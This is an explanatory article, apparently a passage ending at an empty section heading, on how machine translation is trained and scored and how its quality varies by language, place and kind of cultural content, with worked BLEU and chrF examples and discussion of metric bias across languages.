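# Cultural and Regional Differences in Machine Translation Quality

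## How machine translation works and how its quality is measured

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech from one human language, the source language, into another, the target language. Online services such as Google Translate and DeepL have offered it for years, and chatbots now translate too. A system that writes excellent German may write poor Kazakh, and it may also translate an article about one country better than an article about another, even when both are in the same language. The size of these differences depends a good deal on the texts the system was trained on, and their measured size also depends on how the output was scored.

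### Learning from paired and unpaired text

Current systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The most direct way to train one is with sentences paired with their human translations, from sources such as parliamentary records, film subtitles and multilingual websites. The network receives a source sentence and the first few tokens of its translation, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token the human translator used more probable. After many millions of adjustments, the network can translate a new sentence by producing one probable token after another.

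Paired text is scarce for most languages, so developers also use unpaired text, which is easier to find, through a technique called back-translation. To build an English-to-Estonian model, for example, they run ordinary Estonian text through an existing model that translates it into English, then train the new model on the resulting pairs. The new model learns to produce Estonian from genuine Estonian text, even though the English translations may be clumsy.

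A dedicated translation system learns only or mainly to translate. The usual example is NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), Meta's model for 200 languages. A general-purpose large language model (LLM) starts by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text in many languages. Most of that text has no paired translation, but some does, for instance on bilingual web pages. Translation is one of many tasks the model can do.

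General language models and dedicated translation models have been converging. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard et al., 2026) describes how the company Cohere turned a general model into a translation model in five steps. The first extended the model from 35 languages to 50 and was the only step to use translation pairs made by people. The second trained the model on machine translations that another model had graded as good. In the third, the model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors and a third model corrected them, for up to ten rounds. Training then made the corrected version more probable than the draft. The average quality score over 14 languages rose from 71.3 to 80.1 between the first step and the third. The fourth step rewarded the model for output that an LLM judge rated highly, but it made translation worse in a few languages with little training data.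 The paper attributes this to the judge, which was weak in those languages, and Cohere needed a fifth step to repair the damage. Synthetic data can therefore supplement a small supply of text, but its benefit is limited by how competent the models that make and grade it are in the language.

Researchers call a language high-resource if developers have plenty of text in it, both with and without translations, and low-resource if they have little. The cutoff varies between studies; the NLLB team set it at one million sentence pairs. The English–French training set from a 2014 translation competition has about 36 million sentence pairs. Researchers who gathered the publicly available Nepali–English data in 2019 found about 560,000 pairs, most of them strings from software menus.

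### Test sets and references

To score a system, evaluators run it on a test set, a fixed collection of texts, and often compare its output with a reference translation, usually a human one. The best-known competition between systems takes place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built the 2025 test set. They collected recent material, such as news articles from February 2025, so that the systems were less likely to have trained on it. They kept only texts originally written in the source language, because translated prose differs from original prose in ways that distort the results. For news, speech and social media, they also used a small model to estimate how hard each document would be to translate, and discarded the easier ones. Human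 translators then wrote the references.

Many of the studies of low-resource languages use FLORES+, whose history Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) trace in *Languages Still Left Behind*. The dataset's makers took 3,001 English sentences from three sister projects of Wikipedia: Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professional translators put the sentences into 101 languages, with several rounds of review and a declared quality standard of 90%. A later version, FLORES-200, doubled the number of languages, and volunteers and researchers have kept adding more under the name FLORES+.

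FLORES+ contains the same sentences in every language, so it can test a system between any two of them without a separate test set for each pair. For 200 languages, that makes about 40,000 directions. But in a test from Yoruba into Thai, both the source text and the reference are translations from English, and the subject matter is whatever contributors to three English-language websites chose to write about. Taguchi and colleagues also rechecked samples in four languages and judged many of the translations to be below the declared standard.

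### Counting overlaps: BLEU and chrF

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts how many word sequences an output shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "the baker sold warm bread at dawn", and two systems produce these outputs:

- the baker sold warm loaves at dawn
- the baker sold warm beard at dawn

Each output has seven words, and six of them occur in the reference. Four of its six two-word sequences also occur there ("the baker", "baker sold", "sold warm", "at dawn"), as do two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. BLEU takes the fourth root of the product of these four shares, 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, which gives about 0.49, or 49 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. BLEU also lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference, which does not apply here. Evaluators usually pool the counts over a whole test set before they calculate the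 score.

chrF does the same with sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. It combines the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, and gives the second more weight. The table shows the word counts, which are the same for both outputs, and the first of the two character shares.

| Length of sequence | Words matched (either output) | Characters matched ("loaves") | Characters matched ("beard") |
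|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 24 of 28 | 27 of 27 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 20 of 27 | 23 of 26 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 18 of 26 | 20 of 25 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 16 of 25 | 18 of 24 |
| 5 | not used | 14 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| 6 | not used | 12 of 23 | 14 of 22 |
| Score | BLEU 49 | chrF 69 | chrF 79 |

In this contrived example, BLEU gives the sensible translation and the absurd one the same score, and chrF scores the absurd one higher because "beard" has the same letters as "bread". chrF is useful for languages such as Finnish or Turkish, where one word takes many endings, because it gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending, while BLEU gives none. Scoring errors like these partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but not where good translators routinely differ in their choice of words, as they do over dishes, customs and jokes. And since the scores depend on how a language builds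 and spells its words, a 30 in one target language need not indicate the same quality as a 30 in another.

### People marking errors

Human evaluation avoids the problem of relying on a single reference translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark every error in a translation and record its type (such as mistranslation, omission or grammar) and severity. A formula then converts the errors into a score. In the version Taguchi and colleagues use, a minor error counts for 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 10, and they divide the total by the number of words, so a 100-word text with two minor errors and one major error loses 7%. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. The annotator highlights each error, marks it as minor or major without recording its type, and scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. WMT used ESA for most language pairs in 2025 and for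 its 2026 evaluation, in which annotators marked more than 560,000 errors in the output of 48 systems.

Individual ratings are noisy. For *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) asked ten annotators with degrees or training in English to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points on a 100-point scale. Averages over many passages are far steadier, though the method of averaging can matter. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) found that their own entry at WMT 2026 ranked thirteenth of 44 when scores were averaged over passages, but twentieth when they were averaged over documents. The entry did badly on transcripts of speech, which counted for more in the average over documents because each transcript was a document of a single passage.

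### Learned metrics and LLM judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so most studies use automatic metrics instead. A learned metric is a model trained on earlier human ratings to predict how people would rate a new translation. COMET and MetricX are the best-known families. Some versions compare the output with both the source and a reference translation, while others need only the source. Unlike BLEU, a learned metric can treat "warm loaves" as an acceptable alternative to "warm bread". MetricX-24 estimates errors on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better, while COMET scores usually run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

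Kanojia and colleagues compared three metrics that work without a reference translation against WMT's human ratings from 2025. For pairs of translations of the same passage, the metrics' scores agreed with human preferences 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The researchers also used two of these metrics to choose the best of many machine translations for each document. This sometimes selected fluent text in a larger neighbouring language over a real translation. Of the 198 documents chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian.

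Developers can also tune a system to a metric, on purpose or not. The organisers of WMT warned in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own drafts. The entry Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues later reported that human annotators ranked it considerably lower.

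The newer substitute is the LLM judge, a general model instructed to grade translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tell their judge that it is an impartial bilingual evaluator and ask it which of two translations is better, regardless of order or length. Other judges give scores. The one in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one score from 1 to 5 for translation quality and another for following instructions. With GEMBA, a widely used family of prompts, the judge gives a score out of 100.

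These judges have improved quickly. In 2025 they were already good at ranking whole systems, but Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that metrics using a reference translation still did better on single passages. A year later the judges led on both counts among the main methods. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison over eight translation directions. For agreement with human ratings, averaged over passages and systems, the LLM Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.83, the character-based metric chrF 0.75 and an older COMET model 0.74. Most of the gap between Gemini and chrF comes from single passages. For ranking whole systems, Gemini scored 0.92 and chrF 0.89.

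LLM judges and human annotators disagree in one way that bears directly on cultural content. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ran an LLM judge over the 2026 entries. The judge ranked machine output that a person had corrected best, with an average rank of 1.3, and put translations that people had written from scratch in the middle of the table, at 13.3. Kim, Park and Kim suggested that either the from-scratch translations were less polished or the judge marks down translators who depart from the structure of the source. According to Kanojia and colleagues, the human annotators ranked the from-scratch translations first, which favours the second explanation. Translators often have to depart from the source to convey a pun or an unfamiliar custom.

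### The leading systems at the end of 2026

General-purpose LLMs, and systems built around them, lead the field. Kocmi and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall in 2025. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the 2026 human evaluation, the six strongest entrants were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and the University of Amsterdam's UvA-MT. Judging by their titles in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, TRIVE and Wayfinder are LLM agents, programs that call on models repeatedly to draft and check a translation. Lumen is the exception, a specialised translation model with only 14 billion parameters.

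Most open translation models scored well below the same six entrants. For 2,541 passages, Kanojia and colleagues entered output from smaller open models, including the dedicated translation systems TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5, and annotators scored it 14 to 17 ESA points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on these passages as on the rest, so they were no harder.

That gap may already be closing. In tests from November 2026, the Tencent Hunyuan Team compared its new dedicated model, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, with more recent LLMs on four sets of texts. With GEMBA as the judge, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.3, GPT-6.1 Sol 83.0 and the Tencent model 81.9, while Microsoft's online translator scored 69.9. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first under the team's own scoring method, but it was also one of the two judges.

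It is harder to rank the familiar online services. Dranch (2025) reported in his slides on that year's competition, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere give two sets of scores from 2026. On that year's WMT texts, with an LLM as judge, their own model scored 83.6, DeepL's newest system 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. On an older test set, scored with a learned metric, DeepL came first with 81.8 and Google Translate, at 80.8, was ahead of several large LLMs. The two tests differed in their texts as well as their scoring method. WMT (2026) attached instructions to its texts, such as a glossary or a level of formality, and counted ignoring them as a translation error. An ordinary translation service may have no way to take such instructions, so part of Google Translate's low score may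 have little to do with how well it translates.

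## What counts as cultural bias in translation quality

A ranking of translation systems averages over texts that differ in many ways. Someone who complains that a system works badly for Nigeria may mean that its Yoruba is poor, that it mistranslates English articles set in Lagos, that it gets the names of Nigerian dishes wrong, or that it makes mistakes in hospital leaflets. Each of these problems can occur without the others, and they need different fixes.

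### Four differences

An invented sentence, "Anna asked her brother about the bread in Leeds", helps to distinguish them. Each row of the table changes only one feature. The translation is from English into Chinese in every row except the one on languages.

| Difference between | What changes | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | The source or target language | The same sentence in Chinese and in Kazakh |
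| Places written about | The country or region in the text | "the bread in Leeds" and "the bread in Ibadan" |
| Kinds of cultural content | The kind of culture-specific item | "the parkin in Leeds" and "Bonfire Night in Leeds" |
| Subject areas | The topic | "the bread in Leeds" and "the anaesthetic in Leeds" |

A system's quality differs only by language if it translates every version of a text well into Chinese and every version equally badly into Kazakh. It differs by place if the system is equally good in both languages but, in both, gets Leeds right and turns Ibadan, a Nigerian city, into Islamabad. It differs only by kind of cultural content if the system gets both cities right and translates cakes from both countries equally well, but translates their festivals equally badly. Such a system might translate parkin (a Yorkshire ginger cake) sensibly but turn Bonfire Night (the British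 commemoration of a failed plot to blow up Parliament) into an evening round a campfire. A system with none of these faults might still write "painkiller" for "anaesthetic", which is a difference between subject areas and does not involve culture.

Real test sets rarely vary only one factor, but some come close. Taguchi and colleagues ran experiments in a single language, Jinghpaw, spoken mainly in northern Myanmar. NLLB models did best on FLORES+ but poorly on stories and conversations, so their measured quality depended on the type of text. *Cultivar* (2026) uses versions of its source texts set in different places. Its tests of 32 models suggest that they translate content set in the United States better than content from the target languages' own regions.

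Translation quality can vary with the kind of cultural content. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to grade translated sentences from classic novels on a seven-point scale. Sentences whose cultural items were all geographical or ecological averaged 5.03 for accuracy in context, compared with 4.39 for sentences with "language symbols", abstract expressions whose meaning is not the sum of their words. *Be My Cheese?* (2026), in which native speakers rated seven LLMs in 15 languages, also found that the models repeatedly mistranslated figurative language, and that good grammar was a poor guide to how well a model handled cultural content.

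The annotators who worked with Taguchi and colleagues reported that many English sentences in FLORES+ were so specialised or culture-specific that they were hard to translate naturally. A low score in one of the annotators' languages may be due to the language, the subject or the background of whoever wrote the sentence, and FLORES+ does not separate these causes.

### Newmark's classes and the translator's options

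Several of these studies sort cultural content with a scheme from the translation scholar Peter Newmark, whose *A Textbook of Translation* appeared in 1988. Newmark proposed five classes of culture-specific item, which Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *XCR-Bench*, illustrate with examples such as these:

- ecology: the khamsin, a seasonal desert wind in Egypt
- material culture: the shamagh, a checked headdress from the Gulf
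- social culture: the majlis, an Arab gathering for discussion
- organisations, customs and ideas: the barangay, the smallest unit of government in the Philippines
- gestures and habits: the chin flick, a sign of dismissal in parts of Italy and France

The boundaries between the classes are loose. Kabir and colleagues put jeans under material culture when a man wears them with a T-shirt, but under social culture when someone wears them to the office on a Friday because the firm allows it. In *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sorted items by their Wikipedia categories, which put a Japanese expressway under material culture and a Dutch football club under social culture. A "culture" score on a collection like that depends a good deal on proper names. Gestures have almost disappeared from the research. Yao and colleagues found no Wikipedia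 category to match them, and Kabir and colleagues have no class for them, although one of their sentences describes a man crossing his fingers before an exam.

Translators handle such items in several ways, which scholars have classified differently. Dickins, in *Procedures for Translating Culturally Specific Items*, reviews three influential lists, including Newmark's, which has twelve procedures in the version that Kabir and colleagues use. Five options cover most cases, and the table applies them to two dishes that Yao and colleagues discuss. Polenta has a recorded Chinese name that only imitates its sound. Milk toast, an American breakfast of toast in warm milk, had no recorded Chinese name. Asterisks mark invented entries.

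| Option | "Polenta" into Chinese | "Milk toast" into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "polenta", in Latin letters | "milk toast", in Latin letters* |
| Transliterate | *bōlúntǎ* | *mǐ'ěrkè tǔsī** |
| Translate literally | Not possible, as the word has no parts to translate | *niúnǎi tǔsī*, "milk toast" |
| Describe | "cheese corn porridge" | "toasted bread soaked in milk" |
| Substitute | *yùmǐ zhōu*, the corn porridge of northern China | Soy milk with fried dough sticks* |

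The polenta in the test sentence was polenta concia, which contains cheese. When told only to translate, GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) left "polenta concia" in Latin letters and translated milk toast as just "toast". When the prompt included the recorded name for polenta, the model used it. It produced "cheese corn porridge" only when the prompt included an explanation of the dish or the model had first written one itself. A native Chinese speaker found that version easier to understand than the human reference, which had only *yùmǐ zhōu* (corn porridge). For milk toast, the model gave the literal translation when the prompt included an explanation from Wikipedia, and described the dish only after writing its own explanation.

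A translation can also combine the options, as in "polenta, an Italian corn porridge". When Kabir and colleagues asked LLMs which procedure they were using, the answer was often a combination of two.

Yao and colleagues also had an annotator rank English-to-Chinese translations from several systems by how easy the cultural items were to understand. Descriptions won most of their comparisons with every other option, substitutions beat everything except descriptions, and literal translations beat transliterations. The ranking comes from one person and covers one language pair. Judging by ease of understanding also favours explanation, which can be wrong for fiction, where a character in Milan who orders "cheese corn porridge" would not sound like a local.

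Substitution can cause worse errors. Annotators for Kabir and colleagues adapted a sentence about decorating the house for Halloween to other cultures. They replaced Halloween with the Lantern Festival in the Chinese version, Durga Puja in the version for Bengali speakers in India, and Eid-ul-Fitr in the version for Bangladesh. Any of these might suit an advertisement, but all of them would be false in a news report about an American family.

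### Semantic and communicative translation

Newmark distinguished two aims of translation that can conflict. Semantic translation stays as close as it can to what the author wrote and meant, while communicative translation tries to give readers a text they find natural and understand at once. For example, when someone turns up just as they are being discussed, a Chinese speaker may say, literally, "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", referring to a warlord of the second and third centuries. A communicative translator writes "speak of the devil", while a semantic translator may keep Cao Cao, particularly if the book mentions him later.

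The choice of standard can reverse the ranking of two translations. One measure used by Yao and colleagues compares the output with recorded translations of the item. For polenta, the transliteration *bōlúntǎ* gets a perfect score by this measure, while "cheese corn porridge" scores zero because its Chinese version shares no characters with *bōlúntǎ*. Their other measure is whether a reader finds the item easier to understand than in the reference translation. Readers found "cheese corn porridge" easier to understand than the reference, and *bōlúntǎ* harder.

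Yuan and colleagues found the same conflict in whole sentences. They told LLMs to translate one way or the other, and an LLM judge graded the results on five criteria. The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of seven.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Fidelity | Naturalness | Mean of all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.10 | 4.61 | 4.96 |
| Semantic | 5.18 | 4.52 | 5.03 |
| Communicative | 4.94 | 4.94 | 5.03 |

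Someone who cares about fidelity should prefer the semantic translations, and someone who cares about naturalness should prefer the communicative ones. The overall mean does not show this difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, since its translations became both less faithful and slightly less natural under the communicative instruction. The judge's scores are imprecise, as are human scores. Two professional annotators agreed only moderately about the same translations, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 depending on the criterion.

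Without instructions, most of the models produced translations closer to their semantic versions than to their communicative ones. A test that rewards adaptation to the reader will therefore give them lower scores, but a line in the prompt can partly change this tendency, so the lower scores are poor evidence that the models lack cultural knowledge.

### Bias and difficulty

A low score for texts about one country may mean that the system serves that country worse than it could, or that the texts would trouble any translator. It makes sense to keep the word "bias" for the part of the gap that difficulty does not explain. One way to estimate it is to give the same texts to competent human translators. If S is the system's average score and H the humans', on texts about countries A and B, then:

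unexplained gap = (S_A − S_B) − (H_A − H_B)

Suppose a system scores 80 on American texts and 65 on Nigerian ones, while human translators score 90 and 85. The system's gap is 15 points and the humans' is 5, so 10 points need an explanation other than the difficulty of the texts. The comparison works only if the translators know both countries or have time to look things up, since someone brought up on American television may have the same blind spots as the system. The scoring also has to be equally fair to both sets of texts. *Cultivar* calls the better scores on American content "US-centric bias", and the label fits if good translators would find the other content no harder.

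*Names that change script.* A Spanish translator can copy "Leeds" and "Ibadan" from an English text, while a Chinese translator has to write both in Chinese characters. If a system gets fewer names right in Chinese than in Spanish, this extra step may be the only reason. But since both cities require the same step and have standard Chinese forms, *Lìzī* and *Yībādān*, a system that reliably gets only Leeds right is biased.

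Chinese people's names are hard to translate from English back into Chinese. An English article about a woman called Li Wei doesn't show the tones or characters of her name, and many Chinese names are spelled that way in English. Without another source, the translator has to guess. An English text about China can therefore be harder to translate into Chinese than one about Leeds, so a lower score for it isn't necessarily evidence of bias. But Yao and colleagues expected items from countries that speak the target language to be easiest, since a translation certainly exists. Most of the systems they tested showed this pattern in French and Spanish, which share an alphabet with English. The results were less consistent in Chinese and three Indian languages, where NLLB showed no such advantage.

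Some concepts have no standard term in the target language, which makes them hard for human translators too. Chinese has none for milk toast, so most of any gap in translation quality between milk toast and, say, pizza reflects difficulty rather than bias. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-3.5, unaided, translated it as just "toast", because a competent translator would not leave out the milk. Missing database entries can also make a language seem to lack more terms than it does. Yao and colleagues counted an item as having a translation if Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, listed one. By that count, 92% of the items in their English–Chinese texts had a translation, compared with under 10% in their English–Telugu texts. The texts were different, but much of the gap probably reflects how few people have filled in the Telugu entries.

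Some dishes are hard to translate only because they are rare in the training data. Wiener schnitzel is made of veal and has an established Chinese name that a translator could easily look up, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both turned it into fried pork when Yao and colleagues tried them. (The sentence compared it with a Shanghai pork chop, which may explain the mistake.) Rare words are harder for a model to learn, so this could also be called difficulty, but a dish that is rare in the training data may be common where it is eaten. Amala, a Yoruba staple often made from yam flour, is uncommon on the English-language web but common in Ibadan. One such mistake is little evidence of bias. If the mistakes cluster in the food of particular countries, that is bias whether or not anyone intended it, though how clearly it shows depends on how evaluators average the scores.

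Scarce data does not explain every bad translation. GPT-3.5 copied "polenta" into its translation even though it could explain the dish when asked. Yuan and colleagues found this problem more widely, with models sometimes picking the right rendering in a multiple-choice question but still translating the sentence badly.

Comparing two places that share a language removes some of these complications. Kabir and colleagues gave eight LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, English sentences containing a Western item and asked for versions adapted to Bengali culture. They compared the output with annotators' choices for the Indian state of West Bengal and for Bangladesh. The output of all eight models was closer to the West Bengal choices, by 0.5 to 3.4 points out of 100. The models tended to replace Christmas or Halloween with the Hindu festival of Puja rather than with Eid, although most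 Bengali speakers are Muslim and more of them live in Bangladesh than in West Bengal.

The source sentences were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The evidence is still thin, because only 5 of the 16 comparisons between the regions were statistically significant and the task was adaptation rather than ordinary translation. The Bangladeshi annotators' choices may also have been harder to predict.

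### The objection that culture is not trivia

All these tests treat culture as a set of named things. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) object to this approach across language technology. They surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to separate one culture from another. In 28%, the researchers conceded that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Benchmarks also stay fixed as cultures change.

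Their deeper argument, which comes from sociolinguistics, is that datasets of statements of the form "people in this group do that" are collections of stereotypes. An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" is probably from the Midwest. Americans also believe that Midwesterners say "pop", and such a belief can outlive the facts. Pittsburgh's reputation for being unpretentious goes back to its industrial workers, but many of its residents now work in hospitals and universities. The same behaviour can also mean opposite things. In one study, Asian American teenagers put on a "foreign" way of speaking both to accommodate their immigrant parents and to mock their classmates.

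How much of this criticism applies to a translation test depends on where the test's sentences come from. Kabir and colleagues started from collections of cultural facts, such as which finger Americans wear a wedding ring on, and had LLMs write sentences around them, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues criticise. Yao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and from novels, where writers had mentioned the cultural items for their own reasons. If such a text mentions polenta, the translator has to deal with the word, and checking whether a Chinese reader learns what the food is doesn't require a theory of Italian culture.

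Zhou and colleagues allow for this reply. They say they are not dismissing the usefulness of such datasets, and they suggest that much of the field would do better to aim at localisation, which means adapting a product for a stated audience and purpose. A recipe app might offer local substitutes for an ingredient. For a health chatbot, how much users know about medicine may matter more than their nationality. By that standard, a test built on dishes and festivals is reasonable if its makers specify who is reading and why. Those details would also settle whether a semantic or a communicative translation is preferable.

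Defenders can also point out that items need not be trivial. Kabir and colleagues include social norms and values, such as punctuality and self-reliance, and found that LLMs did worse on these than on visible things when asked to identify or supply the Western item in an English sentence. But the answer key can favour one valid version over another. If a family in the English sentence plans a "long drive" to relax, a Bengali version might replace the drive with rickshaw rides and street food, or keep it, as people in cities now take such drives. Kabir and colleagues accept both as valid. However, where annotators disagreed, an expert chose one version, and the models' answers were scored on how close they were to it.

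Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a test of individual items misses errors of style and slang. A system could translate the name of every dish in a novel correctly and still make the teenagers' mockery sound polite.

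## Whether scores can be compared across languages

Multilingual test results usually come as a table with one score per language. The languages with the lowest scores are not necessarily the ones the system translates worst, because BLEU favours some languages over others and the newer metrics are uneven across languages in their own ways.

### The same mistake in English and Turkish

Suppose a system translates a German sentence into English and into Turkish. The references, which mean the same, are:

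- the guests set off from our new hotels by bicycle last night
- misafirler dün gece yeni otellerimizden bisikletle ayrıldı

Turkish takes 7 words where English takes 12, partly because a single word, *otellerimizden*, means "from our hotels". If the system writes "my" for "our" in both languages, the English output has one short word wrong, while the Turkish output has *otellerimden*. BLEU counts that whole word as wrong although most of it is right, and because the sentence is so short, most of the longer word sequences include it. The English score is the fourth root of 11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9, or 73. The Turkish score is the fourth root of 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or 49.

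The table adds a second case, in which the system makes no mistake but puts "last night" (*dün gece*) at the start.

| Output | BLEU in English | BLEU in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| "my hotels" instead of "our hotels" | 73 | 49 |
| No mistake, but "last night" comes first | 87 | 51 |

The faultless Turkish translation scores about the same as the one that names the wrong owner of the hotels. Turkish speakers can also reorder a sentence more freely than English speakers, so a good translation can differ from the single reference in more ways. A larger test set doesn't correct this, because the effect shifts scores in the same direction across sentences.

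Scores are also hard to compare for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words, so a program has to decide where to divide the text. "I like the library" takes six characters in Chinese (*wǒ xǐhuān túshūguǎn*). If the output has *túshūshì* ("reading room") instead of *túshūguǎn*, five of the six characters match the reference, but only two of the three words do. In 2025 Lavie and colleagues used BLEU's usual settings, which split Chinese into characters and Japanese into words. A variant called spBLEU removes that arbitrary choice by using the same splitting program for all languages, but grammar and word order still affect its scores.

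### Metrics that learned from few languages

Learned metrics could in principle avoid these problems because they can accept different wordings, but few languages have the human ratings needed to train them. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project at Meta to translate 1,600 languages, points out that xCOMET and MetricX were trained on a handful of translation directions. Both metrics start from a model trained on text in about a hundred languages, so they will return a score for Lao, but nothing in their training makes that score comparable to one for German.

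If most of the rated translations into low-resource languages in a metric's training data were bad, the metric can also learn to predict ratings fairly well by giving those languages low scores and relying less on the translation itself. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics tend to follow the distribution of quality in each language.

LLM judges don't need to be trained on ratings, but their training data also contains far more text in some languages than in others. At Cohere, a judge made translation worse in the languages it was weakest in, which suggests that this imbalance matters in practice.

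### Equal translations with unequal scores

Measuring the unevenness directly requires translations into several languages that are known to be equally good. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a way to make them. GPT-4o inserted serious errors, one at a time, into human translations of 102 English sentences from FLORES+ in nine languages. Each error was an addition, an omission, a mistranslated phrase or a phrase left in English. Native speakers then rejected errors that did not change the meaning or that disturbed the rest of the sentence. Two checkers had to approve each error in six of the languages, while Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had only one checker each.

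The researchers then combined up to five of the surviving errors in a sentence. Under MQM, a translation with three major errors loses 15 points in any language. A metric that uses the same scale for every language should therefore give all nine languages about the same score for the same number of errors. The table shows five of the languages and three of the nine metrics, with all scores out of 100.

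| Target language | COMET, 1 error | COMET, 5 errors | xCOMET, 1 error | xCOMET, 5 errors | chrF, 1 error | chrF, 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 66.5 |
| French | 86.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 | 30.0 | 90.4 | 65.3 |
| Chinese | 90.4 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 37.7 | 74.5 | 41.7 |
| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 | 87.3 | 57.4 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 | 91.4 | 66.7 |

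With COMET, a Sinhala translation with five errors scores about as well as a French one with two (80.4). xCOMET has the opposite bias for Sinhala, and it scores a German translation with four errors (66.1) higher than a Lao one with a single error. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the metric, even within the same metric family, and metrics do not consistently score low-resource languages too low. chrF gives Chinese and Japanese low scores, probably because their sentences have fewer characters, so one bad phrase affects a larger share of them.

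For most of the metrics, scores vary more between languages as the translations get worse. The standard deviation of the nine languages' COMET scores is 2.5% of their mean with one error and 7.6% with five. For xCOMET it rises from 10% to 29%. By this measure MetricX looks worst with one error, at 23%, but this is partly because good translations score close to zero on MetricX, and dividing by a small mean makes any spread look large. If its 25-point scale were reversed, the same spread would be about 2.5% of the mean, like COMET's.

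The 1.5% figure for spBLEU with one error also needs care. These artificial translations copy the reference everywhere except in the errors, so they never lose marks for valid but different wording. Real output does, which is a large part of why BLEU is uneven. The translations may also not be quite equal, because the checkers confirmed that each error changed the meaning, but not that a missing phrase did as much harm in Lao as in German.

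The researchers found the same pattern in real machine translations that human annotators had marked under MQM, though they could test only German and Russian. LLM-based evaluators also had this problem. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts an LLM to mark errors, and ReMedy, a metric built by fine-tuning an LLM, gave uneven scores to Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, all of which have plenty of rated translations.

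Kanojia and colleagues also checked this on real output. They took the translations that human annotators had rated highest at WMT in 2025 and scored them with metrics that use no reference translation. Annotators gave the Chinese translations an average of 99 out of 100 and the Icelandic ones 83, but xCOMET reversed the order, giving the Chinese 0.46 and the Icelandic 0.52. MetricX ranked Chinese above Icelandic, as the annotators did, but it rated Estonian worse than Icelandic, even though annotators gave Estonian 89. Each language had different annotators, so small differences between the human scores mean little, but differences in how strictly people scored are unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between Chinese and Icelandic.

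### How far normalising helps

*XQ-MEval* proposes a simple correction. For each language, one computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a metric's scores over translations with zero to five errors, and then replaces each score with

z = (score − μ) / σ

A translation one standard deviation above the French mean then counts the same as one that far above the Sinhala mean.

To test this, the researchers assembled ten imaginary translation systems, each with a known number of errors, and ranked them by their average score over all nine languages. Agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation), was already high and rose slightly, for example from 0.89 to 0.93 with COMET and from 0.83 to 0.88 with MetricX. The task was easy because the imaginary systems were far apart in quality. On the harder test of ranking single translations,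 COMET's agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.48. On real WMT output from 2024 in German and Spanish, another metric's correlation with human rankings rose from 45.1 to 46.8 out of 100.

Normalising puts scores from different languages on a more similar scale, but it can't fix a metric that often gives the worse of two translations in the same language the higher score. It also needs translations of known quality in every language, and so far only nine languages have a set. Subtracting each language's average score on ordinary system output would not be a substitute, because if a system really is worse at Lao, the subtraction would remove that difference along with the bias.

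### Reliability in low-resource languages

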